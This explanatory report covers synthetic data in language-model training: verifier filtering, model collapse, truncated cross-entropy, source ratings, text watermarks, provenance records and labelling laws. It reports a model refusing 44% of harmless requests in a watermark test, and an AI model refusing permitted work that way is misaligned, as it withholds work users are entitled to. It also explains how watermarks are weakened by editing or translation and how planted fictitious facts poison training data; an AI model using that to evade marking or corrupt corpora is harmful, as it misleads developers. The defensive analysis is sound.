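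The team then trained new eigenvalue models on up to 10 million generated answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator was trained on. The new model was worse than the generator when the answers weren't checked, but accuracy nearly doubled with perfect checking. The new model beat the generator from a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps all the good answers and about half of the bad ones.

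A better model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, the team trained Llama 2 on human summaries of about 38,000 news articles and had it summarise 307,000 articles. They then trained new models on summaries selected in different ways. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the summaries it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on Llama 2's own selection worked better, perhaps because it favoured articles that were easy to learn from.

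The best selection method compared each generated summary with one that a professional had written. Training on the top 12.5% beat training on all the human summaries. However, this method needs a human summary of every article, and it measures only how many words the two summaries share, so a summary with 1791 in place of 1871 would score almost as high as a correct one.

### Where a test can be exact

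In programming and mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. It can run a program on examples with known results, compare a final answer with a stored solution, or verify each step of a formal proof. A developer can then generate millions of attempts and keep only the ones that pass.

Even these tests check only what somebody specified. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2020, 2023 and 2024 but wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. A formal proof is safer because a computer checks every step, but someone still has to state the right theorem.

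A program can't calculate when a lighthouse opened, so a verifier has to compare the date with other sources, which may have copied one another. The first reports of recent news may be wrong and not yet corrected. A language model can compare the sources, but if it learned the wrong lighthouse date, 1791, from the same pages, it will mark that date as correct.

The number of claims makes fact-checking training data harder. If each of the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's final web selection contained ten factual claims, a verifier that was right 99% of the time would misjudge 315 million claims. Many of those mistakes would probably concern obscure subjects, for which the verifier has the fewest sources.

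### How a selector's bias takes over

An imperfect verifier can improve a model at first but then limit further improvement. Suppose the true average height in a town is 170 cm, and a small sample gives an estimate of 174. A verifier who believes the average is 171 accepts only generated heights that fit that belief. Over repeated rounds, the estimate improves from 174 towards 171. But if the first estimate had been 170.2, moving it towards 171 would have made it worse.

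Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study linear regression when each new model trains only on synthetic data that a verifier has accepted. They prove that the model converges in the long run to what the verifier believes. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end result.

Filtering can produce large early gains. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly generated new digits, filtered them with a verifier and retrained the model. After 40 rounds, the digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images, while a loop without filtering deteriorated badly. The filtered loop improved because the verifier supplied outside knowledge.

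Selecting training data can also reduce its variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations, such as hospitals, that each judge synthetic data by their own limited records. A hospital that treats mostly older patients might reject realistic records of children because they differ from its own.

Qiao and colleagues prove that repeatedly selecting data towards a fixed target can shrink the variance to zero, even when the original data stay in the dataset. Suppose each round adds a batch as large as the original dataset, made up of the half of the generated values closest to the average. If the original data follow a bell curve and the batches are large, 57% of the original variance remains after one round, 14% after ten and about 2% after a hundred. Without the selection, accumulating data in this way would preserve nearly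 all of the variance.

The team proposes that several organisations build a shared reference without exchanging their raw records. This reduced the loss of variety in the team's experiments, but the reference can't represent patients whom none of the organisations treat.

Filters for web text could have a similar effect. The Olmo team, for instance, judged quality partly by how closely text resembled chatbot conversations. If each new filter used the previous model's answers as examples of good text, later corpora would drift towards one style. Sorting pages by topic first, as the Olmo team did, preserves variety in subject better than variety in style.

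Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose training a filter to pull each generation back towards an estimate from examples labelled as good. They say this prevents collapse without increasing the sample size from one generation to the next. But their theorem assumes that random errors shrink to zero, which normally requires samples to keep growing, if only slowly. And if the examples labelled as good are biased, the filter pulls the model towards that bias.

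### Ignoring what the model already expects

Another approach changes what the model learns from the documents without changing the documents themselves. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* of one such training method, truncated cross-entropy. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

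In ordinary training, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Truncated cross-entropy sets the loss to zero when that probability is above a threshold, usually 0.9. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is" learns nothing from that word, but it still learns from the date "1871" in a sentence about the lighthouse if it gave that date a probability of 0.02. The idea is that models are especially confident about text they generated themselves, so ignoring confident predictions reduces the influence of that text.

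The team tested this in six stages on two small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. At each new stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the team added a new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and ended near 15%.

To measure what a model remembered, the team had it choose between true and false continuations of passages from the training data. Guessing would score 50%, and the team counted any score below 75% as failure. On facts from the first batch, which the models had rewritten most often, Llama failed between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after three rewritings with the new method. The headline result that models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data comes from this comparison, although the conclusion of *ForTIFAI* gives the figure as 1.7.

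The gains on broader tests were modest, and some were unrelated to synthetic data. When the models trained on Wikipedia text, the new method put Llama 1.9 points ahead before any rewriting and 1.7 points ahead at the end. Gemma's lead fell from 1.3 points to 0.9. On a more varied dataset, however, Llama's lead grew from 1.8 points to 2.6, which suggests some protection.

The experiment used a single model that kept rewriting its own data. A model may be less confident about text from other companies' chatbots, which makes up much of the AI text on the web, so the method might ignore less of it. The method also cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, so a false date that the model predicts with low confidence still has its full effect on training.

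*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) later tested how the method affects a model's confidence. The researchers had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on a separate test hardly changed, but it became overconfident. Its accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident about fell from 87% to 80%.

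Truncated cross-entropy largely prevented the rise in overall confidence, but did not clearly improve the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a single run, keeping only the answers the model was most confident about made its overconfidence worse. Letting the model do the selecting had helped with news summaries in Feng's experiment, but there the model was also choosing among new articles. In a closed loop on the same questions, the model can reinforce its own mistakes.

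### Older and licensed text

Developers can avoid most AI text without a detector by using pages saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They need to use the date an archive saved the page, because a website can put any date on an article. Crawls from before then contain some machine-written spam and machine translations, but very little chatbot prose.

An old page can still be wrong. The scanning error that produced "vegetative electron microscopy" was in digital text long before chatbots, and so were many hoaxes. A 2015 page that gives 1791 for Cape Orrin did not get the date from a chatbot, but it is otherwise no better than a page from 2026.

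Information in archives also goes out of date. If 5% of the facts that were still correct became outdated each year, about 81% would remain correct after four years and 60% after ten. A lighthouse's opening date would stay correct, but its visiting hours, the local mayor and the advice on a medicine might change. A model trained mostly on old pages may also be more likely to give outdated answers, because thousands of pages name the previous mayor and only a few name the new one.

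Archives of older text can supply most of the material on history, literature and settled science, but developers need newer sources to cover what has changed. Those newer sources need the most checking because AI text is most common in them and there are the fewest independent pages to compare them with.

Licensing can supply recent human writing. A newspaper knows who its reporters are, keeps dated versions of articles and publishes corrections. But a licence does not guarantee that people wrote everything, because reporters and paid contributors can use chatbots. A developer could require publishers to disclose chatbot use and check drafts or interview notes for a sample of articles. Licensed collections also favour organisations large enough to negotiate a deal, so they may leave out a local history society that has the only reliable page on Cape Orrin.

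### Rating sources and adding corrections

Developers can reduce false claims by blocking known propaganda sites or giving less weight to unreliable ones. When a site exists mainly to spread propaganda, blocking it takes little effort and removes little else. The Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl came from one site, so a single rule could remove them.

The rule would not catch copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the text that matched Chinese state media. Searching for the copied passages would catch more, but a propagandist can use a chatbot to reword them.

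Ratings are less precise when a source mixes true and false claims. Suppose a local news site is right 80% of the time. Excluding 1,000 of its claims removes 200 false ones and 800 true ones, some of which may appear nowhere else. Giving the site less weight keeps the true claims but also the false ones. If many developers bought the same ratings, their models would share the rating company's mistakes, much as Yi's models converged on their verifier's beliefs.

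Adding fact-checks avoids this loss because the developer does not have to delete anything. Morgan Wack and other researchers found encouraging evidence that adding them may improve a model's answers. The value of this method depends on whether the improvement extends to differently worded questions and to false stories that no article has covered. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models, for example, could name the right capital but often failed to use that fact in the guessing game.

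The main limitation is that fact-checkers concentrate on widely seen claims, whereas a few false pages probably have the most influence on subjects that hardly anyone writes about. Developers could look for such subjects by asking a model the same question several times and noting where its answers conflict, then pay a historian to check the records and write a page. This would not reveal errors that the model repeats consistently, so they would also need to check a random sample of its consistent answers.

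## Marking and tracing AI-generated content

A filter can only estimate from a page's wording whether a chatbot wrote it, but the company that runs the chatbot can mark the text as the model writes it or attach a signed record to the finished file. European law has required many companies to mark their models' output since August 2026. Whether this improves training data depends on how many marks survive on the web and who can read them.

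### Counting the favoured words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In the best-known scheme, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), software uses a secret key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The lists look random and change at every step, but anyone with the key can reproduce them. The strictest version lets the model choose only green tokens. This rules out the right word whenever it is red, so a softer version makes green tokens more probable without banning red ones.

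When a chatbot describes the weather at Cape Orrin, "grey" and "overcast" might fit equally well. The watermarking key might make "grey" more likely after the word "often" and "overcast" more likely after "usually". Readers don't notice, because neither word becomes more common overall.

A detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, their share should be close to the share expected by chance, and *BiMark* (2025) describes the standard test for an excess:

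z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green at each step and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones,

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

so the count is 4.2 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Chance alone would produce such a high count less than once in 50,000 texts, as long as the detector doesn't count repeated phrases more than once.

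The main advantage of marking over detectors that judge style is its low rate of false alarms. A developer who removed every text with a z-score above 4 would lose only about 0.003% of the unmarked texts.

### How the signal fades

The table shows what would happen to the 200-token passage on average.

| Change | Tokens checked | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Someone quotes only 40 tokens | 40 | 26 | 1.9 |
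| An editor replaces every fourth token | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
| Someone pastes the passage into 1,800 tokens of human text | 2,000 | 1,030 | 1.3 |
| A program without a watermark translates it | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Each replacement affects two tokens. The new token has only an even chance of being green, and so does the one after it, because its green list depended on the token the editor removed. In schemes that use several preceding tokens, each edit affects more tokens.

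Thorough rewording has nearly the same effect on a watermark as translation. Many developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training, so they would need to look for watermarks before the rewriting.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri note in *Watermarking* (2026) that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting the text to remove it. Ordinary editing probably matters more for training data, because most people who post chatbot text have little reason to remove the watermark.

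### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of a green list. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual distribution and pairs them off. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine whether a candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties. The detector recalculates these values for the finished text. They average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text.

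In a round with two candidates, the winner's value averages 0.75 if the candidates are different words, because at least one has a 1 in three cases out of four. If both draws produce the same word, the average is 0.5. When "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, the draws differ half the time, so the average is 0.625. When one word has a probability of 99%, the draws differ 2% of the time, and the average is 0.505.

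When a model assigns nearly all its probability to one year for a lighthouse's opening, the watermark leaves almost no trace in that date, whether the model writes 1871 or 1791. Most of the watermark is in the phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) likewise says that factual passages carry less of it.

Google has used a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google compared nearly 20 million live responses with and without the watermark and found no difference in users' feedback. Anthropic announced its own version in August 2026. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, although six older ones may not carry them reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings.

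Nemecek and colleagues could not test the commercial systems, so they ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of the marked prose answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. These rates are much lower than one would expect from the green-list example, because the team used a setting that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average, which weakens the signal. They also used a simple detector, and a trained one might do better.

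The detector did barely better than chance on computer programs. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because code leaves little choice of words. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. The share of programs that worked fell by 3.1 percentage points in one model and did not clearly change in the other.

For screening training data, access to detectors is a bigger obstacle than their accuracy. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Developers who want to screen web pages for training are not among the groups it names. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking, but Nemecek and colleagues report that each provider uses its own scheme and keys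 and that no shared detector exists. Even if a developer had 190 keys, testing every page against all of them would raise the false-alarm rate in the green-list example from 0.003% to about 0.6%.

A company can already look for its own watermark. Google, for example, could remove some of Gemini's text from its web crawl, which would weaken the loop in which a company's models learn from their predecessors' output. Text generated by other companies' models would remain.

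### Looking for a watermark without the key

Outsiders can also look for signs of a watermark in a model's choices. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude models to write out a 40-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in the last digit. A watermark should make the model pick a particular fruit more often after some digits, however the sentence begins.

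In September 2026, the share of the most popular fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked, and by 7 and 12 points for two models without watermarks. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

Anthropic later added watermarks to both comparison models. The variation in Claude Sonnet 5 then rose from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern close to Fable's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. An open model without a watermark had also varied by 59 points, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark. Sonnet's change after watermarking is better evidence, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a given text is watermarked.

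### Traces in models that train on marked text

A watermark can also show that one model was trained on another's output. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned Llama 1 on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text.

Each preceding pair of words has its own green list, so the new model learns to favour green words only after pairs that appeared in the marked text. The team therefore scored hundreds of thousands of tokens that followed such pairs. The table gives the share of training text that was marked when they found the trace with a p-value below 1 in 100,000.

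| Access to the new model | Tester kept a copy of the marked training text | Tester did not |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1% | 5% |
| Only its answers | 1% | About 10% |

When the team did not remove repeated text, the test produced overwhelming but false evidence that models had trained on marked text. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace in a model that had trained on marked text but did not remove it, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

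The trace may be much weaker for the watermarks now in use. In a separate experiment by Sander and colleagues with only marked training text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. The version of SynthID-Text that Desyatirikov ran on open models uses four preceding tokens by default, and Anthropic has not disclosed its setting. The experiment scored only 30,000 tokens, so a longer test might still detect a trace.

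"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" examines fine-tuning on about 14 million tokens, which the model saw three times. One company's output would probably make up a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus with trillions of tokens. Even a clear trace would not identify the pages a model trained on or show whether they contained errors.

Later researchers have adapted the idea to find out whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses watermarked rewordings of the dataset. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) develops tests for models that pick up only part of a watermark.

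In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) planted invented facts about a made-up subject in training data, because a filter might remove a word pattern. Models memorised the facts, especially when the passages were long and varied. A publisher could therefore check for unauthorised training by asking a model about the subject. But the method works the same way as data poisoning and adds false statements to training data.

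### What a signed record proves

Files can carry a record of their origin separately from their content. The most widely used standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the records are called Content Credentials. Anthropic attaches them to images and some other files that Claude produces, and some camera manufacturers use them for photographs.

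To make such a record, software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It combines the fingerprint with statements about the file, such as which tool made it, and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key made those statements about that file, and that nobody has altered the signed content since. It does not prove that the statements are true. A camera could correctly sign an authentic photograph of a plaque that gives the wrong date, 1791, for the Cape Orrin lighthouse.

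Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove its provenance record. Copying text out of a document leaves the record behind, whereas a watermark stays in the words. Software that prepares a training corpus also extracts plain text from pages, so the record would not reach the corpus unless the developer saved it separately. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made the content.

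### Records for whole datasets

Developers can also keep their own records of where training data came from. A record for one document might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Address of a forum post about Cape Orrin |
| Date saved | 14 March 2024 |
| Licence | The forum's terms, which allow training |
| Changes | A model turned the post into a flashcard in June 2026 |
| Model used | Name and version |

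A developer can keep a record that links each AI-generated flashcard to the post it was based on. If someone finds that the post has the wrong date, the developer can then remove both. Without the link, the flashcard would stay in the training data. The record also shows whether the post was published before chatbots existed and whether the developer may use it.

Such records work best when developers start them during collection, because a page's source is hard to reconstruct after the page has been copied, cleaned and rewritten. The public summaries that EU law requires, such as OpenAI's, are not detailed enough to trace an individual false claim.

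### The law in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*.

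The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the duty now applies to both.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty does not apply to standard editing or changes that leave the original and its meaning substantially intact. Nemecek and colleagues write that computer code falls under the same duty as other text, but the Commission's guidelines exclude source code and very short sequences of characters.

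The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026, describes practical ways to comply. Under the amendment, following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

China's rules for labeling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require visible labels and identifiers in a file's metadata. Online platforms must also check and preserve the labels, as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) explains.

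Since 2 August 2026, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) has required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio from their own systems. The duties do not cover text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, which adds that lawmakers are already considering changes. From January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance records in the content they distribute and let users see them, so more of these records may survive online.

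| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main duty | Providers mark output | Providers label output; platforms check labels | Providers disclose origin and offer a detector |
| Developers must use marks to select training data | No | No | No |

None of the three laws requires a developer to check for marks when choosing training data. A company can mark everything its own chatbot writes and still train its next model on text from other chatbots, marked or not.

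### Unmarked models and shared authorship

Much AI text will carry no watermark. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the software that picks each word and can leave the watermark out. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that developers can train a model to produce watermarked text without that software, but that fine-tuning on ordinary text can remove this ability. A propaganda operation could therefore avoid the watermark even though ordinary users of a commercial chatbot would leave it in.

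Gaps in watermarking and detection limit how much AI-written text a developer can filter out. As a rough example, suppose that 100,000 of a million documents are AI-written, 70% of those come from services that add watermarks, and detectors catch 60% of the marked ones. Even with every watermark key, a developer would remove 42,000 AI-written documents and leave 58,000, reducing the AI share from 10% to about 6%. Filtering would still help limit habits that a few popular chatbots spread, but the remaining text would include any that people had deliberately kept unmarked.

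Many texts have both a human and an AI author. Suppose the keeper's grandson dictates his memories of Cape Orrin, and Claude turns them into clear prose. The page may carry Claude's watermark even though every fact came from him. Anthropic says the mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Claude's translations carry the mark too, so removing all marked pages could delete human knowledge translated into languages with little other text. If Claude corrects only the spelling, it may change too little for the mark to be detected.

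Marks could still help developers judge whether sources are independent. Suppose ten pages give the date as 1791 and nine carry the same chatbot's watermark. A developer should not treat those nine as separate confirmations, because the date may have come from one model or from one article that the model kept finding through search. The pages might also be separate people's work that the chatbot only edited. To find out, someone would have to trace the date back to its source, such as the harbour records.
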